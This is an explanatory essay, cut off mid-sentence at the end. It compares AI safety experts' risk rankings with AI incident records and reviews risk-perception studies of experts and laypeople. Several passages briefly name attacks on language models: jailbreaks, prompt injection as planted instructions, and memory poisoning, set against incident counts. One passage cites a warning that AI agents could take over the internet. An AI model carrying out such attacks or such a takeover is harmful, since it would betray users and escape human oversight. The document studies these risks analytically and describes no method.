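# Why AI safety experts' risk rankings differ from what goes wrong

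## What do AI safety experts rank, and what are the rankings compared with?

In AI safety, a risk ranking orders the things that can go wrong with AI from most to least important. People who work on AI safety sometimes rank risks in surveys, but far more often they do so by choosing what to study, document or test. Research on risk perception, the study of how people judge hazards, offers a way to examine those choices. The field grew out of disputes over nuclear power in the 1960s, when scientists wondered why the public feared a technology that they considered safe. Researchers can now ask a similar question about AI safety experts by checking whether their worries match the records of harm from AI systems.

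For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 which three kinds of risk concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. An automatic classification of 988 incidents from the database put 193 under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and its totals imply that only about six fell under weapons and cyberattacks.

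The experts could still be right, because they were considering the years to 2030, when one attack could outweigh thousands of scams, while the database covers the past. The fraud label also includes plagiarism and fake sexual images, not just scam calls.

### Whose rankings

The term "AI safety expert" covers several jobs. Safety researchers study how AI systems fail, developers build models and document them, evaluators test models before release, and risk managers decide what risks an organisation will accept. Saeri and colleagues accepted anyone onto their panel who had two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The panellists came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues describe them as risk specialists without a forecaster's record of accurate predictions.

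Developers, researchers and risk managers don't necessarily agree about AI risks. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared what developers and researchers write about risk. Developers focus on bias and on technical faults in their own models. Social, economic and environmental harm accounts for 18% of researchers' risk statements but less than 2% of the developers' catalog. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a paper on who takes responsibility after AI harms, lists product managers, risk officers and engineers as the main intended users of the AI Incident Database. These people are responsible for products, and a panel of researchers and policy advisers may not represent their views.

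### Four kinds of ranking

Judged severity is how bad an expert thinks the harm would be. Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to divide 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. An expert who puts 20 points on negligible, 20 on minor, 30 on substantial, 20 on severe and 10 on catastrophic has a mean severity rating of 2.8.

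This mean differs from expected harm, which is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. On the five-point scale, a catastrophe counts only five times as much as a negligible event, however many people die in it. For instance, dangerous capabilities, meaning AI systems with abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm, scored 3.49, only slightly above false information at 3.44. Yet the panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue, compared with 12.8% for false information. The top five risks scored within 0.05 points of one another, so their exact order means little.

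Stated concern is what people name when someone asks what worries them. In the same survey, overreliance on AI ranked eighth of 24 risks by stated concern and twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may be more salient, or that experts care about things the severity scale leaves out. The gap may also come partly from a difference in who did the rating. Experts rated severity only in areas where they claimed knowledge, which left between 34 and 163 raters per risk, whereas everyone could choose any risk as a top concern.

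An attention share is the percentage of a group's risk statements, papers or tests that concern one kind of failure. To measure it for developers, Rao and colleagues gathered 461,181 model cards, the short documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risk, and about 85% of those sections had no substantive content, mostly because the developer had left the template unchanged. The rest contained 37,401 mentions of risk. Many were copies, so a popular model whose card other developers reuse can shift the developers' share even if no developer's views have changed. For researchers, the comparison used 967 risks from 43 published frameworks.

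The last kind of ranking is what developers test before release. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), looked at published results for seven leading models of the time. The developers of almost all these models reported scores on shared tests of ability, such as mathematics and coding. Most entries for shared safety tests were blank, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two safety tests. Developers also test in private, so the blanks are evidence of what they disclose but only weak evidence of what they leave unchecked.

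One person can hold four different rankings without contradiction, because each ranking uses a different criterion. An evaluator at an AI company might think an engineered pandemic would be the worst outcome but worry most about teenagers' attachment to chatbots. She might publish on bias, because good datasets exist for it, and spend her working week on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), because the next release depends on that work.

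Practical limits also make the rankings differ. Someone who can do nothing about the gravest risk has good reason to work on a lesser one, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask which risks anyone could reduce. Some risks are also harder to measure. Stanford HAI points out that a fairness measure built for hiring may not suit a clinic, while tests of jailbreak resistance apply more widely. A risk may therefore place low in the testing ranking because it is hard to measure, rather than because anyone thinks it is small.

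### A common set of categories

Rankings can be compared with harms only if both use the same failure classes, or categories of things that can go wrong. Most of the comparisons use the MIT risk taxonomy, which Peter Slattery and colleagues built by sorting risks from published frameworks. It now draws on 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

The table's examples for privacy, misinformation, misuse and system failure come from *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which lists them among recent additions to the AI Incident Database. The image search example comes from Rao and colleagues, and the other two illustrate the taxonomy's definitions.

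| Domain | Subdomains | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | An image search for "CEO" returns row after row of men, and the first woman is a Barbie doll |
| Privacy and security | 2 | A contractor allegedly runs students' data through a commercial chatbot |
| Misinformation | 2 | Lawyers file a brief that cites cases a chatbot invented |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | A scammer clones a daughter's voice for a fake kidnapping call |
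| Human–computer interaction | 2 | A user comes to depend on a companion chatbot and follows its bad advice |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6 | A data centre's electricity use adds to carbon emissions |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | A delivery robot fails to detect glass and crashes into a bus shelter |

Some risks fit more than one category. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could go under weapons and cyberattacks, in the misuse domain, or under dangerous capabilities, in the system-safety domain. Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the single most relevant category. Some similar categories differ by intent, so a chatbot that gets a fact wrong belongs under misinformation, while a propaganda campaign that uses the same chatbot belongs under misuse. Older comparisons use a version with 23 subdomains, which lacks the later subdomain on risks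 from several AI systems interacting.

### Where incident records come from

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that aviation became safe by archiving and studying its failures, while AI companies kept repeating mistakes because nobody had built a shared record. Members of the public submit reports, mostly news stories. Human editors check that AI played enough of a part, then group all coverage of the same event under one incident number. Rao and colleagues found that, by January 2025, editors had grouped 4,406 media reports into 869 incidents. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would add their own records, but companies in particular hold back because a written account of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit.

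Stanford HAI counts 233 incidents in the database for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Its annual totals stayed under 100 until 2022. The totals change as editors add older cases.

Additions have since sped up. Atherton's earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) listed 108 new incident numbers for November 2025 to January 2026, and Atherton counted 148 for May to July 2026. Over the nine months, 365 numbers were added (1254 to 1618), slightly more than in all of 2025. The comparison is rough because a new number can belong to an old event. The latest batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and a series of cases from Kosovo that Atherton collected by going back through local news.

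The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that draws on news articles instead of submissions. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem to involve neither harm nor a threat of it, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, where harm happened, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify each article, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. A final step merges duplicate events.

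The OECD's count of incidents reported in the media is much broader. Stanford HAI reports a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the coverage into 14 themes, including child safety, privacy and cyberattacks, and tracks how each theme's share changed.

In mid-September 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards combined. One of the hazards was an interview in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI agents could soon be able to take over the internet. Comparisons of expert concern with recorded harm should exclude such entries, because otherwise experts' warnings are counted as both concern and harm.

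The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to label 1,600 incidents, all taken from the AI Incident Database, so agreement between the tracker and the database doesn't independently confirm either. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes two passes. In the first, the model summarises an incident, lists the harms and assigns a domain and subdomain. In the second, it rates the severity of those harms without seeing the original news reports, because commentary in the reports had contributed to errors. The ratings cover ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. Saeri and colleagues used the same ten for their expert panel, which makes the two sets of severity scores easier to compare than most.

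The labels are approximate. In spot checks, Mylius found that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Human raters also disagree with each other. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

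### Terms for judging a ranking

The simplest way to test a ranking is to compare each failure class's attention share with its incident share, which is the percentage of recorded incidents that fall in that class. Neither share is a base rate, which is how often an event happens in a defined population over a defined period, such as burglaries per thousand homes per year. The 362 incidents of 2025 can't be turned into a base rate because nobody knows how many times people used AI systems that year. The choice of denominator can even reverse a trend. The OECD notes that AI incidents have recently drawn more media attention but have shrunk as a share of all AI news.

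Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a well-calibrated person gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happen. Base rates make calibration easier. Saeri and colleagues saw more disagreement over risks with no past cases, such as AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, than over risks like cybercrime, where past cases provide a starting point for estimates.

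Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, as when a traveller who has just read about a plane crash overrates the danger of flying. A deployment shift is a change in an AI system's users, uses or scale that changes which failures occur. One example is the move from using chatbots as office tools to using them as companions. Stanford HAI observes that most safety frameworks check for factual errors and toxic output, so they miss harms that arise in an ongoing relationship with a chatbot.

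These ideas suggest three explanations for a gap between expert rankings and recorded harm. Familiarity may lead experts to give extra weight to the failures they meet in their own work, because those examples come to mind first. Adversarial framing, which presents a risk as the work of a malicious person or an AI system with a hostile goal, may make a danger seem more likely than an equally common accident. Or the rankings may fit an earlier period because experts have been slow to revise them after a deployment shift.

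## How can anyone tell that a risk ranking is wrong?

Experts' worries can differ from what incident databases record without being wrong. For example, if 300 AI-assisted frauds happened every year and each cost its victim $50,000, they would cost $15 million a year in total. If there were also a 1% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that does $10 billion of damage, the expected cost of the attack would be $100 million a year, almost seven times as much. In 99 years out of 100, an incident database would record 300 frauds and no attack, but experts would still be right to spend most of their time on the attack.

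This comparison depends on the 1% yearly chance of an attack. If the chance were 0.15%, the attack and the frauds would have the same expected cost, and below that the frauds would be worse. The experts' ranking is correct only if such an attack happens more often than about once in 670 years, and a few years of incident data can't establish that.

Some real hazards have this shape. In *Pandemic risk* (2017), Fan, Jamison and Summers estimated that influenza pandemics cause an average of about 720,000 deaths a year, although most years have no pandemic. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) covers 184 events at nuclear power plants. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 accounts for 60% of their total cost, so a tally made in 2010 would have included at most 40% of it. Chernobyl, the next most expensive, cost about a fifth as much as Fukushima, according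 to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015).

A ranking can also sensibly be based on something other than expected loss. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, separates expected loss from stressed loss, which is the loss in a stated scenario that is severe but plausible. A bank that could absorb 300 frauds but not a $10 billion attack might reasonably rank the attack first, even if the chance of it happening in a given year were only 0.1%.

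### How little quiet years prove

If the attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, the probability of five years without one is 0.99^5, or about 0.95. If the yearly chance is 10%, the probability is still about 0.59, so five years without an attack is the most likely result in both cases.

| Yearly risk | Probability of 5 quiet years | Probability of 25 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
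| 1% | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.07 |

The likelihood ratio measures how far evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For five quiet years, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.59, or about 1.6 in favour of the 1% risk. To update a belief, multiply the prior odds by this ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

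Someone who began with even odds between the two risks should now think the lower one 62% likely. Someone who was 80% sure of the 10% risk should still be 71% sure of it. Reaching a ratio of 10 would take about 24 years without an attack, whereas one year with an attack would give the same ratio in the other direction. A ratio of 10 between a 1% risk and the 0.15% risk at which the attack and the frauds break even would take about 270 years without an attack.

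Medical researchers have the same difficulty with rare side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut called the rule of three. If none of *n* patients has the side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The shortcut needs more than 30 observations, so five years without an incident require the exact calculation, which gives a yearly risk of up to 45%.

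These calculations assume that the risk stays constant and that somebody would notice the event. The first assumption is doubtful for AI, because a year without incidents when models are weak is little evidence about a year when they are strong. *Missing data as data* illustrates the second assumption with a city that has no reported burglaries. The zero is good evidence that burglaries are rare if 99% of residents answered the question, but poor evidence if 10% did.

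A longer record may not help if common and rare events have different causes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models attackers who want money and attackers who want destruction. The first group hits peripheral targets and carries out most of the recorded attacks, while the second aims at the shared systems everyone depends on. In this model, estimates of the worst losses based on past attacks are wrong however many attacks the record contains, because most of those attacks come from the group that wants money.

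### Faults in incident data

Even for frequent harms, which should be easier to judge, the record has faults. Most obviously, it depends on news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI contributed to it, record it and pass the record on. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. Small differences at each filter multiply. If 80% of chatbot scandals but only 50% of unfair credit decisions passed each filter, a scandal would be about 17 times as likely to reach the database.

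News interest also changes over time. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that recorded cases of AI discrimination and misinformation fell in 2025. The systems may have improved, or journalists may have moved on to deepfakes. Coverage does not always follow danger. A study cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) found that news attention per fatal aviation accident rose between 1996 and 2017 even as accidents became rarer.

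Incident counts can't show whether a system has become more dangerous or just more popular unless they are compared with how much it is used. Mengesha and colleagues made this comparison for US users who raise suicide or self-harm with a chatbot. They found two matching incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They then used OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use to work out how often chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Conversations in which this happened rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but all conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. The estimate assumes that all chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and Mengesha and colleagues gave only 59% weight to the conclusion that use was growing while harm per conversation fell.

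Slow harms often involve no specific event to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that a journalist could cover. Some databases exclude such harms by design. In *RiskNet* (2026), Zhang, Ye and colleagues count a news article as an incident report only if it identifies a main actor, an AI system, a type of incident and a time or place. They put general discussion of a harm in a separate category.

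Sudden and deadly harms can also be missing from incident records. Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* quotes an expert who believed that AI-enhanced drones had already caused between 1,000 and 100,000 extra casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. That is a guess with a hundredfold range. But if even the lower figure is right, the half-dozen or so weapons and cyberattack cases among 988 classified incidents badly understate the harm.

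Definitions of an incident also change and differ between databases. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed that the AI Incident Database separate incidents, which involve a harm or near harm, from issues, which involve only a risk of harm. It also introduced variants, which are near-repeats of a known incident. A chatbot that invents court cases for a thousand lawyers could count as a thousand incidents, or as one incident and 999 variants. The OECD's monitor processes news in four-day windows, so it may instead count a later article about an old event as a new event.

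Even careful editors have trouble deciding what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped officials to wrongly accuse families of fraud. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty part of the system came into use, and it is hard to say when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care. The database has one entry for the whole scandal. Most of the 12 self-harm entries for 2025 concern one person or one safety test, but one draws on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and another on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas across several platforms. Mainly because of these two, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the 12 entries represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

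### The prevention problem

If experts rank a risk highly, developers may defend against it and prevent most of the incidents that would have shown it was serious. The experts then appear to have exaggerated the risk.

A possible case comes from OWASP, a software security nonprofit that publishes a list of the top ten risks in applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compared a vote by about 29 practitioners with 6,639 labelled incidents. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads, came first in the vote and twelfth in the incident data. Lambros and Wilson, who both help lead the OWASP project, suggest that companies defend against it so actively that few successful attacks become public. Poisoning of an AI system's long-term memory came fourth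 in the vote and sixteenth in the incident data, a gap that Lambros and Wilson attribute to the threat being new.

Both explanations are plausible, but the numbers would be the same if practitioners had simply overrated the two attacks. Counting blocked attacks doesn't show whether they did, because the count also rises when a company spends more on detection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes this problem in AI companies' reports on banned accounts. Comparing similar systems with and without the defence would give better evidence, as would studying a period when the defence failed. If unprotected systems also suffer little harm, the high ranking is more likely to be a mistake.

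### Whether people agree on severity

Expected harm requires a severity for each incident as well as a count. In the pilot study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the two reviewers' agreement on severity was only 0.31. This figure is a weighted kappa based on 100 pairs of ratings, because both reviewers rated each of the 10 incidents for ten kinds of harm. The statistic is

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

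The pilot used a version of kappa that squares the distance between two ratings, so ratings of 1 and 2 add 1 to the disagreement and ratings of 1 and 4 add 9. A kappa of 0.31 means that the reviewers' disagreement was 69% of what would be expected by chance, given how often each reviewer used each rating. By convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair" agreement.

With only 10 incidents, the figure is imprecise. The 100 pairs give much less information than 100 independent judgments would, because each group of ten came from the same news reports and all 100 came from the same two people. The sample was also not random, because it had one incident from each of the seven domains and three more from the most common domains.

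Kappa can be low even when people usually agree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of raters gave the same verdict on 84.7% of the comments that human reviewers had made on scientific papers, yet kappa was 0.12. This happens when nearly everything belongs in one category, because raters would then often agree by chance. The same effect may have lowered the score in the pilot, because most incidents cause only a few of the ten kinds of harm.

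The pilot also found that several language models matched the human level of agreement on severity. This is weak evidence that automatic rating is practical, because the two human raters often disagreed. Raters seem to agree much more on the type of risk. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to sort incidents into the 24 MIT subdomains and found a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90. Both models came from Anthropic and may share some mistakes, although the main one also agreed closely with a human on 100 incidents. Estimates of fraud's share of recorded incidents are therefore more reliable than estimates of its share of the damage.

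### Past counts and future harm

Experts might object that their job is to rank future harm, so comparing their rankings with past incidents tests the wrong thing. This objection is strong for new and rare dangers. A ranking based on past incidents would have put Fukushima-sized accidents too low until 2011, and it would leave out risks from AI capabilities that don't exist yet.

The objection is much weaker for harms that are frequent and visible. If frauds happen independently at a true rate of 300 a year, the count will fall between about 266 and 334 in 95% of years. An expert who expects 100 frauds next year will know by the end of that year that either the estimate or the count is wrong. The expert can still argue that fraud will fade by 2030, but that is also a forecast that can be checked when the time comes.

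Some social scientists doubt that AI researchers should be making such forecasts. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticise a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. They argue that asking this treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that the resulting numbers obscure how uncertain and divided the field is. They instead asked researchers what one thing worried them most. Of the 4,260 people in their final sample, 3,718 answered. About 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation, 3% existential risk and 1% fraud.

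The critique is right that a probability for a unique event comes without a record of accuracy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about predictions of AI that matches the full range of human abilities. But asking researchers to name their main worry has problems too. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may still name misinformation, so the 3% figure doesn't show that researchers consider extinction unlikely. The answers also date from mid-2024, and only 7.6% of those invited replied. Most importantly, later events can't show that a worry was false in the way they can show that a probability was badly calibrated. Asking for probabilities on questions that will soon have definite answers would meet much of the critique and still allow the forecasts to be checked.

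### Tests that can expose an error

Forecasters have to specify exactly what would make a forecast right. For questions about AI harm, Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking how many events of a given kind happen in a given period among a given group with a given exposure. "AI fraud will get worse" then becomes "Among UK bank customers who receive a cloned-voice call in 2027, how many will send money?" An expert can also forecast which of two failure classes will cause more harm next year, which tests the ranking directly.

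Forecasts of rare events have to be pooled to be tested. According to Thompson, the expert panel surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave each of 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical safeguards. If the risks were independent, the chance of no catastrophe in that period would be below 30%. The risks overlap, so the panel's estimates probably imply a higher chance. Even so, reaching the end of 2030 without a catastrophe would be some evidence against the estimates as a set.

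For frequent harms, measuring rank agreement between expert attention and incidents is fairer within a severity band than across all risks. This means taking failure classes whose typical incidents are about equally bad and checking whether experts give more attention to the more common ones. A $50,000 fraud would not be compared with a $10 billion attack, because they fall in the second and fourth of the MIT scale's five levels. Lambros and Wilson did not divide their risks by severity. They found a weighted kappa of 0.20 between the practitioners' ranking and the incidents, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, which is compatible with either no agreement or a moderate amount.

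The second MIT level runs from $10,000 to $1 million, so one class in that band can cost a hundred times as much per incident as another. Narrower bands would reduce this spread but leave fewer classes in each, which makes it more likely that rankings will match by chance. With four classes, two unrelated rankings match perfectly one time in 24. Because agreement on severity is low, some classes will also end up in the wrong band.

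The remaining test is whether anyone had named or tested a type of failure before it caused harm. Allmendinger and colleagues applied a version of this test to the risk statements that US-listed companies must file for investors. They matched 1,901 incidents to the filings of the companies involved and found that, in 55% of cases, the company had not previously disclosed that type of risk. The rate of prior disclosure was 62% for system failures, such as false output or security holes, and 1% for harms to society, such as disinformation.

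A company could pass this test by listing every risk it can think of, so the results need to be compared with chance. Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed the risk beforehand for 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society. Chance therefore doesn't explain the companies' silence about harms to society, and their record on system failures is only a little better than chance. Filings for investors are still a poor guide to what safety experts think, because a company may leave out a harm that it expects other people to bear.

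The same method would work with dated safety tests instead of filings, as long as researchers account for the prevention problem. A failure that developers found and fixed before release may never cause an incident, so a sample of incidents alone would leave out the tests that led to such fixes. To include those tests, researchers would need a list of everything developers tested, including the failures that never reached the public.

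## How well do experts in other fields judge risks?

Unlike AI incident databases, death registers provide a nearly complete count of a serious harm across a whole country, so psychologists can ask people how common different causes of death are and check the answers. The best-known study of this kind, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), tested judgments about 41 causes of death in the United States, from botulism to heart disease.

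The participants were students in Oregon and local members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. The study shows how laypeople misjudge risks, and other researchers had to find out whether experts do better.

### How laypeople misjudge causes of death

In one experiment, 111 students and 77 League members compared 106 pairs of causes of death. For each pair, they chose the cause more likely to kill a randomly selected American in the next year and said how many times more likely it was. The students chose correctly 71% of the time and the League members 77%. Both groups usually picked the right cause when it was at least twice as common as the other, but they were much worse at judging the size of the difference. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet the students thought on average that accidents killed 25 times as many people.

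In another experiment, 74 students estimated how many people died each year from each of 41 causes. To give them a sense of scale, Lichtenstein and colleagues told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and told the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. These figures also pulled the students' estimates towards them, an effect called anchoring. The students who saw the larger figure gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes.

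| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate after seeing 50,000 | Average estimate after seeing 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

The averages are geometric means, which depend less on a few extreme answers than ordinary averages do. On average, people overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, a pattern Lichtenstein and colleagues called the primary bias.

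The secondary bias concerns particular causes of death. Diabetes killed about twice as many people as homicide, but the students who saw the larger anchor thought homicide killed about four times as many as diabetes. Their estimate for homicide was less than half the true figure, but Lichtenstein and colleagues call it an overestimate because it was high for a cause that common. They fitted a curve to the estimates for all causes, and the students' estimate was about twice the curve's value for homicide and about a third of the curve's value for diabetes.

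Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that availability explained the secondary bias, because murders are easier to bring to mind than deaths from diabetes. They counted the deaths reported in a local newspaper on 184 days. It reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, even though suicide was more common. Causes of death that appeared often in the newspaper also tended to have estimates above the curve, with a correlation of almost 0.6.

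Warning people about the influence of vivid examples did not clearly improve their judgments in one experiment. Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 new students that people overestimate causes of death that are easy to imagine, easy to remember or often in the news, and asked them not to let these things affect their answers. Another 22 students received no warning. Across 31 pairs of causes, the warned students had the highest share of correct answers on 10 pairs, the unwarned students on 12 and the participants in the original experiment on nine.

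A second attempt gave people more help. The students saw 19 pairs that earlier participants had badly misjudged, along with the earlier answers, and tried to improve on those answers. Of these students, 29 also read an explanation of the likely causes of error, with worked examples. About 54% of their answers were closer to the truth than the earlier ones, compared with 52% for 27 students who had no explanation. Even with the explanation, students couldn't tell which way to correct answers they knew were wrong.

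### What people mean by "risk"

People may judge a hazard by more than the number of deaths it causes. In the late 1970s, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein developed the psychometric paradigm to measure what else people consider. Participants rate many hazards on scales such as whether people choose to take the risk and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once. Researchers then use factor analysis, a statistical method that finds ratings that rise and fall together, to reduce the scales to a few underlying factors.

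The main factor in how people judge risks is dread. *How Do People Judge Risks* (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012) lists 12 scales that contribute to it, including how far people can control the risk, whether it is certain to kill, whether it threatens future generations and whether the people who bear it also get the benefits. The other important factor is how unknown a risk seems. A hazard scores high on this factor if it is new, hard to observe, slow to cause harm and poorly understood.

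Nuclear power shows why dread and death counts can differ. In a 1979 study, participants gave it the lowest estimate of yearly deaths but the highest risk rating. That combination can be reasonable if people are thinking about a possible disaster rather than a normal year. But radiation alone doesn't explain the dread. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) points out that people don't dread medical X-rays in the same way and often underestimate their risks. It suggests that people associate nuclear power with nuclear weapons.

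The same three researchers compared laypeople with experts in a study published in 1985. Participants rated the risk of dying from 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, surgery, mountain climbing and spray cans. They gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others relative to it. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) reports that the correlation between ratings and annual deaths was 0.92 for 15 experts, 0.62 for League members, 0.56 for members of a club for business and professional people, and 0.50 for students.

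Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein concluded that most experts treat risk as roughly the number of deaths per year, while laypeople don't. When the researchers asked directly about qualities such as how controllable or voluntary a hazard was, experts and laypeople gave similar answers. The two groups seem to have viewed the hazards similarly but included different things in their risk scores.

### Are experts more accurate?

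In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (2001), Rowe and Wright reviewed all nine studies that had compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judge risks more accurately, or even differently. This challenged the view of many researchers, who had taken the 1985 study as evidence that experts are more accurate. In several of the newer studies, experts such as toxicologists and nuclear scientists saw less risk than the public. But the two groups also differed in social and demographic characteristics known to go with different views of risk, so expertise may not have caused the gap.

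The review doesn't show that experts and laypeople are equally accurate. According to Wright and colleagues, only the 1985 study had checked both groups' judgments against actual frequencies. The other studies showed whether the groups disagreed, but not which was right.

The 1985 study is weak evidence. It had only 15 experts, and nobody could have been an expert on all 30 hazards. The lay participants also didn't know that the researchers would compare their ratings with death rates. Someone who rated nuclear power as very risky because of a possible meltdown would have looked inaccurate, even if they knew that it killed few people each year.

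Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, tried to make the comparison fairer. They tested life insurance underwriters, who assess applicants' chances of dying, against university students. They also asked about frequencies instead of "risk", so that feelings about control or catastrophe would be less likely to affect the answers.

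Both groups estimated how likely a person was to die from each of a range of potentially lethal events, and how likely someone was to die once the event had happened to them. These probabilities can be very different. Rabies, for example, kills very few people in rich countries but nearly everyone who develops symptoms. The participants also compared pairs of events and judged how much deadlier one was than the other.

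The underwriters did slightly better than the students on several measures. Both groups put the events in roughly the right order, but overestimated the two probabilities and underestimated how much the events in a pair differed. The underwriters were better at judging these ratios, but the students were no worse at estimating the probabilities directly. This was true even for the chance of dying once the event has happened, although the chief underwriter had said that such estimates were the essence of the job.

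Wright and colleagues think the underwriters' training may explain this result. Trainees learn to agree with senior underwriters, who may be wrong themselves. Underwriters also rarely find out whether a decision was good. If a customer dies 20 years into a 25-year policy, the underwriter may have made a mistake or the customer may have been unlucky.

Experts can also be too sure of their estimates. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. But they were all judging the same embankment, so they may have shared a mistaken assumption.

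Laypeople are overconfident too. In a follow-up to the lethal-events study, participants picked the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, whereas a well-calibrated person would have been right 99% of the time.

### News, dread and personal experience

Lichtenstein and colleagues proposed availability as an explanation after seeing their results. They didn't specify whether people recall actual deaths or just sense how easily examples would come to mind. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) turned the idea into precise predictions and tested it against other explanations.

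People may judge how common a cause of death is by counting the deaths they remember among their family, friends and acquaintances. They may instead rely on how familiar the cause feels, which Hertwig and colleagues measured by newspaper mentions and by how fast people recognised its name. People might also keep a rough mental record of true frequencies, with random error pulling their estimates towards the average. Or they might know only the averages for broad categories, such as disease and accidents.

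For the first possibility, the basic prediction was:

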